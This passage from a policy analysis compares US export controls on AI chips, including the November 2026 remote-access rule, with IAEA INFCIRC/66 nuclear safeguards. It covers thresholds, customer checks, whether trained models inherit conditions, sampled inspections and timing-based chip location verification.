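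The earlier limit applied to chips shipped to a customer, while the new one applies to computing power made available to restricted companies. A data centre with 50,000 chips can stay below the threshold if it rents only a few hundred to Chinese customers. An operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing the work among several buildings, because the count includes "linked data centers" that share resources and workloads over a network. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to separate the computing they sell to restricted companies from the rest.

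The rule has one exclusion based on what the chips do. A data centre may provide computing to restricted companies for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that picks products for an online shop, if the system does nothing else and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content do not qualify. National Law Review reports that BIS will review other applications case by case.

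#### Finding out who rents the chips

The rule makes companies in the supply chain responsible for finding out who a data centre's customers are. A chip supplier must obtain information about the data centre's customer checks, including whether any customer is directly or indirectly owned or controlled by a party in a restricted country. If the data centre refuses or cannot supply enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

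The presumption gives suppliers a reason to ask about awkward customers they would often rather not know about, because a supplier that doesn't know can lose the sale or be in breach. The checks may have to go beyond the direct customer. Holland & Knight reports that the rule also covers a data centre serving an unrestricted customer that is training AI models for a Chinese company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers and operators to the information they now need, whereas nuclear negotiators settled such rights before the fuel arrived.

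Under this procedure, the operator questions its customers, the supplier collects the answers, and BIS can ask the supplier for them. The procedure includes no independent inspection of the data centre, so a customer that hides its ownership behind a seemingly legitimate company has to deceive only the operator's compliance staff.

#### When the use changes after delivery

If an operator begins renting more than the threshold amount to restricted companies after the chips arrive, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, and the operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the requirement applies to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. Data centres that American companies run abroad are not exempt.

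Where a sale needs no licence, the supplier must warn the buyer in advance that this use will require one above the threshold, and that whoever puts the chips to that use must obtain it (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Like the recipient's undertaking under INFCIRC/66, the notice tells the holder what it may not do with the item, but the holder does not have to sign anything and its government is not involved.

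Operators that were already providing this much computing to restricted companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster quotes the rule. Restricting future exports is close to what the United States did at Tarapur, where it left the reactors in place and stopped sending fuel.

#### More countries and more reports

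Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher in these countries and can add other countries to the list. Shipments to buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

These reports are the closest thing in the rule to a nuclear inventory. For each transaction they give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. National Law Review's list of the contents does not include serial numbers. Without them, an inspector could learn from a report that a site should hold 500 chips of a certain model, but not whether the 500 chips on the racks were the ones delivered. The seller alone sends these reports to its own government, whereas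 at Tarapur the buyer and seller jointly notified an outside body of each shipment.

The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in its country groups. BIS could add the foreign companies and individuals involved to the Entity List.

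The rule also covers companies that design their own chips and have foreign factories make them. Foundries now have fewer ways to show that a chip for such a designer falls outside the controls, and some of the chips need a licence whatever their destination. This resembles restricting the parts for a home-built reactor. Holland & Knight notes that designers with headquarters in Israel cannot qualify for the "authorized" status that would loosen these restrictions, though BIS may already have approved some individually.

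### Whether BIS can regulate a rental

BIS used to tell cloud companies that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale argues that the new rule appears to assert wider authority. It adds that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let the government restrict access to controlled technology through the cloud, which suggests that BIS thought it needed a new law. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS (2026) announced that the new rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

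The rule's defenders can reasonably reply that BIS is regulating the chip, and that the rental matters only as evidence of how the holder is using it. The 2018 act covers in-country transfers, which the regulations define to include a change in an item's end use. American export law has long restricted sales to buyers who intend a forbidden use, so the licence requirement is easiest to defend when a supplier knows of the rental at the time of sale. It is harder to defend for an operator whose chips were already installed and who only signs a new customer. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would release such operators from.

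Since 2023, BIS regulations have required a licence for exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in a restricted country. BIS now also maintains that this requirement has always covered a data centre abroad if a restricted company used more than half of the centre's computing power, and it advises companies to disclose past violations voluntarily. National Law Review's commentary treats this as retroactive regulation, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable. A court could accept BIS's reading of the phrase and still think it unfair to punish companies that had relied on the agency's earlier advice about cloud services.

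An item-specific nuclear agreement under INFCIRC/66 avoids this dispute because the recipient has consented to the terms, so nobody needs to ask how far the supplier's domestic law extends. A chip supplier could get part of this benefit by writing the limits on rental into its contracts, and the new notice requirement may push suppliers to do so. But a contract with a private operator would not bind the operator's government, which could still forbid the operator from showing anything to foreigners.

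Congress has also considered the Chip Security Act, which, as introduced in May 2025, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips carry a location-verification mechanism before they are exported. Licence holders would have had to report any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with. Unlike the monthly sales reports, this duty would have covered each chip throughout its life. These rules would address smuggling, but a restricted company could still use a correctly located chip over a network.

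### Licence conditions beside INFCIRC/66

| | INFCIRC/66 agreement | January 2026 terms for China | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who promises | The recipient's government | The exporter, for itself and for its customer's procedures | No one signs an undertaking; American law places duties on suppliers and on holders of the chips |
| Who inspects | The IAEA | An American laboratory before export; BIS afterwards, by methods it chooses | Data centres screen customers, suppliers collect the results, and BIS may demand them |
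| For what purpose | To exclude any military use | To protect American supply and technical lead, and to exclude forbidden users | To deny large amounts of computing power to restricted companies |
| For how long | Under the 1973 formula, until each item is released from safeguards | As long as the chip remains controlled | As long as the chip remains controlled and BIS keeps the rule, including for chips already installed |
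| With what remedy | Report to the Security Council, loss of assistance, a call for return | Refusal of licences, penalties under American law | The same, with loss of future supply and possible measures against tolerant states |

The contrast between companies and governments is less sharp than the table suggests. Washington puts pressure on governments through country-wide licence requirements and the 2022 policy on blocked checks, and it has obtained commitments from at least one Gulf government. In most cases, though, it has no binding promise from a government about a particular set of chips. Doing without such promises saves years of negotiation, but it also means that a state can requisition a private data centre for its army without breaking any promise, though the operator may have broken American law.

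For rented computing, American officials mostly receive information at second or third hand, and the November rule has no step comparable to the IAEA's own counts and measurements. An end-use check could provide one if BIS had enough officers and the host government let them in. The officers would also need access to billing and usage records, since they could find every chip in its rack and still not know who is using it.

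The purposes differ more sharply, because INFCIRC/66 restricts what the buyer may do, while the November rule mainly regulates whom the buyer serves. An operator in Thailand could train a dangerous model for a Thai or European client without triggering section 744.24, while training a harmless model for a Chinese hospital group might require a licence if it used enough chips. The exception for recommender systems shows that BIS can write a condition about the content of the work, but neither set of terms requires safety testing or limits what an approved customer may train. A seller that wanted to advance AI safety could use the same legal mechanisms, but it would have to write different conditions and perhaps offer them to both friendly countries and rivals.

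Chips differ from reactors most in how long they stay useful. The Tarapur station outlasted a thirty-year agreement, whereas large cloud companies write off their servers over about five or six years, although the machines can run for longer. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of 54,000, 3.4 times that of the H100, which came out only a few years earlier. A fixed threshold therefore tightens with each generation, and 223 B300s now pass one that takes 758 H100s. The amount of plutonium in a bomb does not shrink in this way. An H100 also counts in full towards the threshold however old it is, so the rule needs regular revision to keep pace with new chips and to release old ones.

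The supplier's best remedy is to cut off access to new chips, which is more effective because chips age quickly. A buyer that is cut off can keep its old chips running, but it falls further behind competitors with each generation. Criminal penalties, which can reach 20 years in prison, mainly threaten people whom American courts can reach. Nvidia and other suppliers can also withhold software updates, repairs and spare parts. All these threats work best against an operator that expects to keep buying.

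The supplier's freedom to change the terms has a drawback too. The terms of a nuclear safeguards agreement normally stay the same until the parties agree to change them. BIS gave up enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule within four months of publishing it. It also suspended for a year a rule on affiliates of companies it has listed, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. An operator that installed chips lawfully in 2025 may now need a licence to keep its customers. Current US rules give such buyers no assurance of continued supply like the one India sought in 2009.

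## When the products of a supplied item are covered too

Governments that supply reactors worry more about the plutonium that forms in a reactor than about the reactor itself. INFCIRC/66 therefore extends safeguards from the supplied item to the nuclear material it produces, and then to whatever that material produces. A government that supplies AI chips has to decide whether its conditions should also cover the models trained on those chips, since a model can remain useful long after the chips have worn out or been returned to the seller.

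### How plutonium inherits the obligation

Paragraph 19 of the IAEA's INFCIRC/66 lists the nuclear material that comes under safeguards. The list includes material that a supplier provided under a safeguarded deal or that the state volunteered. It also includes material that an operator produced, processed or used in a safeguarded plant, and material that formed in, or through the use of, safeguarded material.

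Suppose a country buys 20 tonnes of low-enriched uranium fuel on the condition that the fuel is safeguarded, and loads it into a reactor it built itself. After a few years the spent fuel contains somewhat under 1 per cent plutonium, perhaps 150 kilograms. Safeguards apply to this plutonium, even though the country did not buy it, because it formed in safeguarded fuel.

The country then sends the spent fuel to its own reprocessing plant, which also handles fuel from a military reactor. Annex I of INFCIRC/66 allows inspectors at such a plant to watch only the storage area until the operator moves the fuel into the rest of the plant. Inspectors measure the safeguarded fuel separately where they can. If the operator has to process it together with other fuel, safeguards apply to everything in that campaign, meaning the period between two wash-outs of the equipment. The state and the IAEA then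 choose which part of the output stays under safeguards, with an allowance for processing losses. Inspections of the plant stop once it holds no safeguarded material.

If the country turns the 150 kilograms into new fuel and burns it in another reactor, safeguards also apply to the plutonium that forms there. According to the IAEA's 1989 study, coverage continues through "subsequent generations" of this material. The main part of the agency's inventory lists the supplied items and their products, and a subsidiary part lists other plants, such as the home-built reactor, while they hold safeguarded material. Exempt material goes on an inactive list.

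The rule is broader if the reactor itself is under safeguards, because it then covers all the plutonium the reactor makes, even from local uranium. No such rule applied to the Canadian-supplied reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test.

### Small quantities, mixtures and substitutes

Paragraph 21 of INFCIRC/66 relaxes these rules for small amounts. A state can ask to exempt up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, 10 tonnes of natural uranium, and larger amounts of thorium and depleted uranium. The kilogram is a weighted total, so either one kilogram of plutonium or about 222 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3 per cent would reach the limit.

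Paragraph 22 exempts the plutonium from any reactor that makes no more than 100 grams a year. At that rate, a reactor would take eighty years to make 8 kilograms, roughly the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a first bomb. The paragraph also exempts material made in reactors below 3 megawatts of heat, as long as a country's exempt reactors total no more than 6 megawatts.

Paragraph 23 covers a domestically built reactor that burns a mixture of safeguarded and other fuel. If the safeguarded fuel contains less than 0.3 of the reactor's fissionable isotopes, the atoms that sustain the chain reaction, safeguards apply to the same fraction of the plutonium produced. At 0.3 or more, they apply to all of it. The fraction is recalculated at each change of fuel. For a reactor that makes 50 kilograms of plutonium, a fraction of 0.2 puts 10 kilograms under safeguards, 0.29 puts 14.5 kilograms, and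 0.3 puts all 50. An operator who wants unsafeguarded plutonium therefore has a strong reason to stay just below 0.3.

Annex II uses the same figure, 0.3, for blending in plants that convert uranium or make fuel. The state must tell the IAEA about the blending in advance so that inspectors can check it. If the safeguarded material supplies at least 0.3 of the fissionable isotopes and raises their concentration in the other material, the whole blend is safeguarded. Otherwise the state can release some of the blend, but the part still under safeguards must match the original safeguarded material in both fissionable atoms and effective kilograms. Effective kilograms weight uranium by the square of its enrichment, except near the natural level, where the rate is flat.

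Dilution is a poor way to escape inspection. Suppose an operator blends 100 kilograms of safeguarded uranium, enriched to 4 per cent, with 900 kilograms of its own natural uranium. The safeguarded part supplies 4 of the roughly 10.4 kilograms of uranium-235, a ratio of 0.38, so the whole tonne stays under safeguards. With 1,900 kilograms of natural uranium, the ratio falls to 0.23 and the weighting formula applies. The original 100 kilograms counted as 0.16 effective kilograms, and to match that, the state has to keep about 1,600 of the 2,000 kilograms of diluted blend under safeguards.

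Under paragraph 26(d), a state can also free material from safeguards if the IAEA agrees to a substitute. The substitute must be the same element, with at least as much fissionable material by weight and a similar or higher concentration, although plutonium may replace the uranium-235 in uranium enriched to no more than 5 per cent. For up to six months during reprocessing, a state can also place uranium enriched to at least 90 per cent under safeguards in place of the plutonium in spent fuel, if the weight of uranium-235 equals that of the plutonium.

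Substitution works because the obligation covers an amount and quality of material, not particular atoms. One kilogram of plutonium is as useful as another of the same grade, so a rule can sensibly put only a fifth of a reactor's output under safeguards.

### Plants built with transferred know-how

A buyer could still learn from an imported plant and build a copy with no supplied parts. In the 1970s some suppliers began to close this gap. According to the IAEA's 1989 study, some agreements also cover technological information transferred with the supplied items, and the main inventory then includes items that the state produces using that information.

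West Germany's 1975 deal with Brazil was a prominent example because it included enrichment and reprocessing technology as well as reactors. The 1976 safeguards agreement for the deal extended to plants that Brazil might build with German know-how. Inspectors cannot tell from a finished plant whether it used that know-how, so the agreement presumed for twenty years that any Brazilian plant of the same type as a supplied one had done so. In guidelines published in 1978, the main exporting governments asked for similar terms for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water technology, over a period that the supplier and buyer would agree on.

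The presumption meant that the supplier did not have to prove copying, but it could also extend safeguards to a plant the buyer had designed independently. AI models raise the same problem of proof, because a model's weights do not show which chips trained it. A chip agreement could presume that any large model trained in the country while the supplied chips were there had used them, unless the operator's records showed otherwise. A state that had refused general obligations would probably see this as a way to impose them indirectly, because operators would also have to show that models trained on domestic chips had not used the supplied ones.

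### One model from two kinds of chip

A buyer that promises not to use its chips for military purposes already breaks that promise if it trains a military model on them. Extending the condition to the model itself matters when the model's purpose changes after training. A state could train a general model for civilian use on supplied chips, move the weights to chips it made itself, and adapt the model there to pick targets for its air force. Unless a condition also applies to the model, the state can plausibly claim to have kept its promise about the chips.

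Suppose a state runs a cluster (a group of connected chips) with 20,000 supplied chips and 80,000 home-made ones of equal power. The supplied chips provide one fifth of the computing power. If the cluster were a reactor burning mixed fuel, paragraph 23 would put one fifth of its plutonium under safeguards. A model trained on the cluster can't be divided this way. In training, each chip usually processes some of the data, and the system combines the results at every step to adjust the same set of weights, so every weight depends on the work of all 100,000 chips. Placing one fifth of the model's later use under the condition would achieve little, because the state could do its military work with the other four fifths.

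A chip is also more like a plant than like fuel, and INFCIRC/66 gives no fraction for a partly supplied plant. For the IAEA's own projects, paragraph 19 covers plants supplied "wholly or substantially", and paragraph 20 has the Board decide what counts as substantial. A chip agreement could likewise have a committee decide on mixed clusters, but the buyer would not know in advance which of its models the agreement covered. Three fixed rules would be more predictable.

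| Rule | Result for the mixed cluster | What inspectors need to know | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of supplied chips covers the whole model | Covered | Whether any supplied chip took part | Hide their part in the run |
| A share of 0.3 or more covers the whole model | Not covered | How much work both kinds of chip did | Add home-made chips until the share falls |
| Models inherit nothing | Not covered | Nothing about the model | Train for a permitted purpose, then move the model |

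Under the any-use rule, the buyer cannot avoid coverage by mixing in other chips, and nobody has to measure how much of the training the supplied chips did. But a model trained almost entirely on home-made chips would be covered if one supplied chip had worked on it for an hour. The buyer would probably keep supplied chips away from its most important training runs. That may suit a supplier whose only aim is to avoid contributing to those runs, but it makes the chips worth less to the buyer.

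The threshold rule is more proportionate but easier to avoid. A state with 20,000 supplied chips can bring their share below 0.3 by connecting 46,667 home-made ones. It could also use the supplied chips for only part of a run. If they joined the cluster above for 50 days of a 100-day run, they would do one ninth of the work. To check the share, inspectors would have to measure the work of the home-made chips, which the state never agreed to open to inspection. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem because a home-built reactor goes on the subsidiary list while it holds safeguarded fuel. The equivalent would be to admit inspectors to the whole cluster while it contains supplied chips.

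A fixed limit on the work done by the supplied chips avoids this difficulty, since inspectors would only have to measure those chips. Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations, the amount of training computation above which the United States briefly controlled model weights. At full rated speed, 20,000 supplied H100s would reach it in about 58 days, and in practice they would take longer. The buyer could not lower the supplied chips' total by adding its own chips. It could split the work into several smaller runs, so the limit would have to apply to all the work that went into a model, including its earlier versions.

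A rule without inheritance is the simplest and the easiest for buyers to accept, but the supplier must then rely on checks during training, when the intended use of a general model may not yet be clear. The case for inheritance is therefore stronger for general models than for narrow systems whose purpose is obvious from the start.

### American rules on foreign products

American export law already has two ways of extending conditions to foreign products. One is the de minimis rule, under which a foreign product generally falls outside American jurisdiction if controlled American parts make up no more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for the most heavily sanctioned destinations. Like the 0.3 ratio, this rule lets a buyer mix in a small amount without triggering the conditions.

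The foreign direct product rule has no such allowance. The version for advanced chips (BIS 2025) applies to a listed chip made abroad if the chip, the factory that made it, or a "major component" of that factory is the direct product of certain American technology or software. One essential machine designed with American technology can therefore bring every listed chip from a Taiwanese factory under American control, even if the machine does only a small part of the work.

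BIS has repeatedly extended this approach. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added new versions of the direct product rule as part of a package on chips and chipmaking equipment. Other versions apply only to certain recipients. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a BIS decision to list two Chinese groups, 13 entities in all, after which foundries needed a licence to send them chips. The 80,000 home-made chips in the example would be free of American conditions only if their factory did not depend on American technology.

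In January 2025 BIS's AI Diffusion Rule extended the same reasoning from chips to models, in effect treating a data centre as a factory and the model as its product. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the rule introduced a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained on more than 10^26 operations. Under section 734.9(l), this included weights produced abroad if controlled chips or computers were the plant that made them or a major component of that plant.

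The section set no minimum share for the controlled chips. For other products, the regulations define a major component as equipment that is essential to production. The mixed cluster's operator could argue that the supplied chips were not essential, because its 80,000 domestically made chips would have finished the run alone in 25 per cent more time. BIS could reply that the run that took place used them all. The question was never settled because BIS did not enforce the rule and withdrew the weights control in November 2026. An exporting government was therefore willing to claim control over foreign models trained on its chips, but it is unclear whether the claim would have held up in practice.

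The November rule puts the condition back on the chips, and finished model weights no longer carry a restriction of their own. Holland & Knight report that the rule covers data-centre customers that provide models to a Chinese company as well as those that train models for one. In these cases, Jones Day note, it also removes the de minimis allowance for American chips built into foreign equipment or mixed with it. The recipient of a model can therefore still affect whether the chips need a licence.

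In a negotiated agreement like those under INFCIRC/66, supplier and buyer could set the limit for mixed clusters before delivery, so they would not have to argue later about what "major component" means.

### Copies, fine-tuned models and descendants

Nuclear accounting works because someone who takes plutonium from a store leaves less behind. Copying a model leaves the original untouched, so an inspector who finds it in its declared place can't tell whether other copies exist. Returning the model to the supplier or deleting it doesn't rule out other copies either. Substitution, in which a state offers an equally capable model in exchange for the release of the first one, fails for a similar reason, because a single copy outside safeguards would be enough for any number of military users.

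The 2025 rule relied on containment instead of counting. For approved data centres, the BIS guidelines required operators to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast information could leave through each interface. If an interface could release the weights within six months, users could have access only through a narrow, well-defined channel. A one-terabyte model would leak out in six months at about 63 kilobytes a second, far less than an ordinary internet connection carries. Such limits make theft by outsiders harder, but they do much less to stop a government that owns the data centre from copying the weights, which is the case a safeguards agreement has to deal with.

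Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, raises the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. BIS applied its controls broadly, and a note to section 734.9(l) kept foreign weights under control after fine-tuning or quantization, which stores the numbers less precisely so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. A separate provision let approved data centres fine-tune controlled models outside a group of favoured countries if this took no more than 25 per cent as many operations as the original training.

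These percentages measure computation, which can be a poor guide to importance. Suppose the home-made chips use 5 × 10^26 operations to train a general model, and the supplied chips then use 10^24 to adapt it to military planning. The supplied chips have done about 0.2 per cent of the work but may have provided the skill that matters most. A threshold on the model would miss this, but a ban on military use of the chips would cover it. An agreement should therefore not rely on inheritance alone.

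Covered models can also help to train other models, by writing training examples, sorting data, or through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, often at much lower cost. The nuclear rule on later generations would cover every model trained with such help, then every model those models helped to train, and so on without end. The rule is manageable for plutonium because each generation needs a physical quantity of material that inspectors can measure. But one covered model could contribute a little to almost every later model in the country, which would turn a narrow condition of sale into something close to comprehensive safeguards. A workable limit would be to cover copies and modified versions of the original weights but leave out models that learned only from the covered model's outputs. That would leave a gap for distillation, but the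 buyer would probably not agree to a condition that closed it.

The obligation would also need a condition for ending. The 2025 rule exempted closed models less powerful than the best model with published weights, on the reasoning that nobody would need to divert them. This exemption resembles the nuclear rule that releases material no longer usable for any relevant activity, and it adjusts as the technology improves. However, the 2025 rule also let developers publish their own weights, which removed the model from control. If a chip agreement did the same, a buyer could end its obligation by publishing the model's weights, so the agreement would have to require the supplier's consent before publication.

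## Counting and locating exported chips

A condition on supplied chips, or on the models trained with them, is hard to enforce unless someone can verify that the chips are still where the buyer said they would be. Nuclear inspectors do this for reactor fuel by following the routine in paragraphs 29 to 57 of the IAEA's INFCIRC/66.

### The nuclear routine

Before any nuclear material arrives at a plant, the state submits information about the plant's design. The IAEA reviews it only to decide whether effective safeguards are possible there, and may ask only for the minimum it needs. It repeats the review before the state makes any significant modification to the plant.

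A similar review of a data centre would establish whether inspectors could reach the racks and how many chips the building could hold. The building's electricity supply gives a rough check on the number of chips. The 20,000 H100s in the earlier example would draw about 14 megawatts before cooling and networking, so inspectors would want to know why a buyer who had declared only those chips needed a 60-megawatt connection.

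The state and the IAEA then agree on a system of records for each plant. Accounting records list the nuclear material, operating records describe how the plant ran, and the state keeps both for at least two years. From these it compiles routine reports, two to twelve a year for a reactor, on the amount, composition, form and location of the material. It must report significant transfers within two weeks, and must report without delay if it has good reason to believe that it has lost more material than the plant normally loses in handling.

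Accounting for chips should be simpler than accounting for uranium, because chips can be counted one by one, whereas uranium sticks to pipes and every measurement of it has an error. But if 1 per cent of 100,000 chips failed each year and the operator threw them away, 1,000 serial numbers would go missing without any chips having been diverted. An agreement would therefore have to make the operator keep failed chips until inspectors had removed them from the inventory, or return them to the supplier.

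During a routine inspection, IAEA staff may audit the records, measure and sample the material, check the plant's instruments and observe its operations. They may also make a special inspection if a report warrants it or if something unforeseen requires immediate action. The agency must afterwards tell the Board the reasons and results. INFCIRC/66 has a lighter procedure for natural uranium and similar material in sealed storage. The state sends two reports a year and promises to tell the IAEA before it removes anything, and the agency may make one routine inspection a year. A buyer storing spare chips in a warehouse could accept similar terms.

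### How often inspectors may come

Paragraph 57 sets the maximum number of routine inspections for a reactor. The number depends on the largest of three amounts, all measured in effective kilograms: the material in the plant, the material that passes through it in a year, and the plutonium or similar material it could produce in a year.

The IAEA makes no routine inspections for up to 1 effective kilogram of nuclear material. It may make one a year for more than 1 and up to 5 effective kilograms, and one more for each additional 5 or part of 5, up to twelve a year at 60. Above 60, inspectors have a right of access at all times, and can come without the usual notice where effective safeguards require it.

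A reactor holding 40 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3 per cent has 36 effective kilograms (the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment), which allows up to eight inspections a year. If the reactor could also make 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, the larger figure would apply and the limit would rise to ten. When deciding how often to inspect within these limits, the IAEA considers the type of reactor and whether the country can reprocess spent fuel.

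A chip agreement could use the same steps with a unit based on TPP. One convenient unit would be 12,000,000 TPP, the amount of computing power at which the November 2026 rule requires a licence for rentals to restricted companies.

| Site | Units of 12,000,000 TPP | Maximum routine visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s | 0.9 | None |
| 5,000 H100s | 6.6 | 2 |
| 20,000 H100s | 26.4 | 6 |
| 20,000 B300s | 90 | Access at all times |

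On this scale, a site with at least about 45,500 H100s or 13,300 B300s would be permanently open to inspectors. Like the November threshold, the unit would need regular revision, or nearly every new data centre would soon pass the top of the scale. Inspectors would also have to count linked sites together, as the November rule does. Another choice is how to weight quality. Squaring the enrichment makes a kilogram of 4 per cent uranium count four times as much as a kilogram of 2 per cent uranium, whereas the TPP of different chips is added without squaring. Simple addition seems reasonable for chips, because developers can link many weaker ones to do the work of fewer strong ones, with some loss of efficiency.

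The actual frequency of inspections could likewise depend on the country. An inspector would have more reason to return often if the operator could move the chips to other data centres it ran outside the agreement.

Inspecting thirty sites three times a year would take 90 visits, equal to nearly a tenth of the end-use checks that BIS completes worldwide for all controlled products in a typical year. Even then, chips could be missing for four months before the next visit.

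### Counting a sample

Inspectors can check a sample of chips instead of every one. For this they need a registry of serial numbers showing which chips should be at which site, the right to choose chips from it at random, and a way to confirm that each chosen chip is present and genuine.

Suppose that 1,000 chips are missing from a stock of 100,000. Each random check then has a 1 per cent chance of picking a missing chip, and the chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 5 per cent. A standard approximation, which allows for the fact that inspectors do not check the same chip twice, gives the number of checks needed:

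n = (1 − b^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)

Here N is the number of chips in the registry, d is the number missing, and b is the probability, accepted by the parties, that inspectors overlook the loss. With N at 100,000 and b at 0.05, inspectors need to check about 298 chips to detect the loss of 1,000, about 2,950 to detect the loss of 100, and about 25,900 to detect the loss of ten.

The number of checks needed to detect missing chips depends much more on the share missing than on the size of the stock. If 1 per cent is gone, about 300 checks are enough whether the registry lists 10,000 chips or a million. Inspectors can also spread the checks over time, since three visits of 100 checks detect a lasting loss of 1,000 chips about as reliably as one visit of 300.

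The parties must therefore decide how large a loss matters. The IAEA treats roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a first bomb, but chips have no natural equivalent. If the parties again borrowed the November threshold, they would need to detect a loss of 758 H100s, which takes about 393 checks in a stock of 100,000. For B300s, they would need to detect a loss of 223 chips, which takes about 1,330 checks. More powerful chips require more checks because fewer of them make up a serious loss.

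A sample can be weaker in practice than the formula suggests. AI servers commonly hold eight chips, and chips may go missing a whole server at a time. Examining all eight chips in a server then adds almost nothing to examining one, and inspectors still need to check about 295 servers to detect the loss of 125 out of 12,500. Losses may also all occur at one site. If the 100,000 chips are spread evenly over twenty sites and inspectors visit five at random, they have a 75 per cent chance of missing that site.

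If each check took two people ten minutes, 298 checks would take them about 50 hours. That is manageable for a few large buyers, but checking every importer of AI chips would take a lot of staff time, which is the main reason for interest in checking location remotely.

### Timing a chip's replies

No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a message limits how far away it can be. In a timing check, a trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number from a known location. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark measures the delay. The signature shows which chip replied, and the fresh number shows that the reply was not recorded earlier.

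If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way. Light covers about 1,500 kilometres in that time, so the chip must be within that distance of the landmark. In optical fibre, where signals travel about two thirds as fast, the limit is about 1,000 kilometres. If the chip is supposed to be in Malaysia and the landmark is in Singapore, a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, which are more than 1,500 kilometres from Singapore.

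A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the chip may be far away, the network may be congested, or the signal may have taken an indirect route. Time spent producing the signature also widens the circle where the chip could be, by about 100 kilometres in fibre for each extra millisecond. Using several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip must lie within all their circles. Telling Taiwan from the coast of China, or South Korea from North Korea, requires landmarks very close by.

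*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, compared several ways of locating chips and judged timing the most promising. It found that chip designers could probably add the function through software alone, and that setting it up and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million. That is about a fifth of 1 per cent of the Trump administration's $450 million budget request for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year, as reported by Avellar and Grunewald. IAPS also expected timing to work better alongside a central chip registry. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* reports that developers have demonstrated timing on Nvidia H100s and that it can locate a chip to within a country. This is precise enough to enforce a ban on moving chips to China, but not a promise to keep them in a particular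 building.

A 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared timing with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and other forms of geolocation, including satellite positioning and a method based on the networks a chip connects to. Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The team assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing met all four criteria, and the others all fell short on security.

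The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. The simulations depend on assumptions about smugglers' behavior, which nobody has measured well, but a result that holds across so many combinations probably does not depend on any single assumption. Feldgoise still says timing has serious limitations and recommends visits as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

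Timing has an advantage for a government that dislikes foreign inspectors, because the landmark can be placed in a neighbouring country. However, the chip must be switched on and able to exchange messages with the outside. Avellar and Grunewald note that the method shows little while chips are in transit or in storage. It also works poorly for a data centre that its owner keeps off public networks for security. An agreement would need a rule for chips that do not answer, such as requiring the operator to explain any chip that has not answered for thirty days and to show it to an inspector on request.

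### What visits, video and attestation add

A visit can establish what a timed reply cannot, such as whether a chip is installed in the declared rack or whether a chip reported as broken really is. Avellar and Grunewald consider visits effective but too labour-intensive for routine use, and would save them for high-risk exports. A video walkthrough directed by an auditor costs less, but an operator could stage it or fake the footage with AI. They suggest checking timing first and using video or a visit when a result looks wrong. INFCIRC/66 similarly links reports to special inspections.

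Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the state of its firmware, the basic software that controls it. It helps inspectors confirm that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its settings. An owner's declaration of where the chips are is much weaker, because it adds no evidence independent of the owner.

Both timing and attestation rely on the secret key in the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose instead recognising each GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) by small physical differences in its hardware. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes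 another approach, in which neighbouring machines regularly confirm that they are still together. This would show if some of them had left, but not where they are.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

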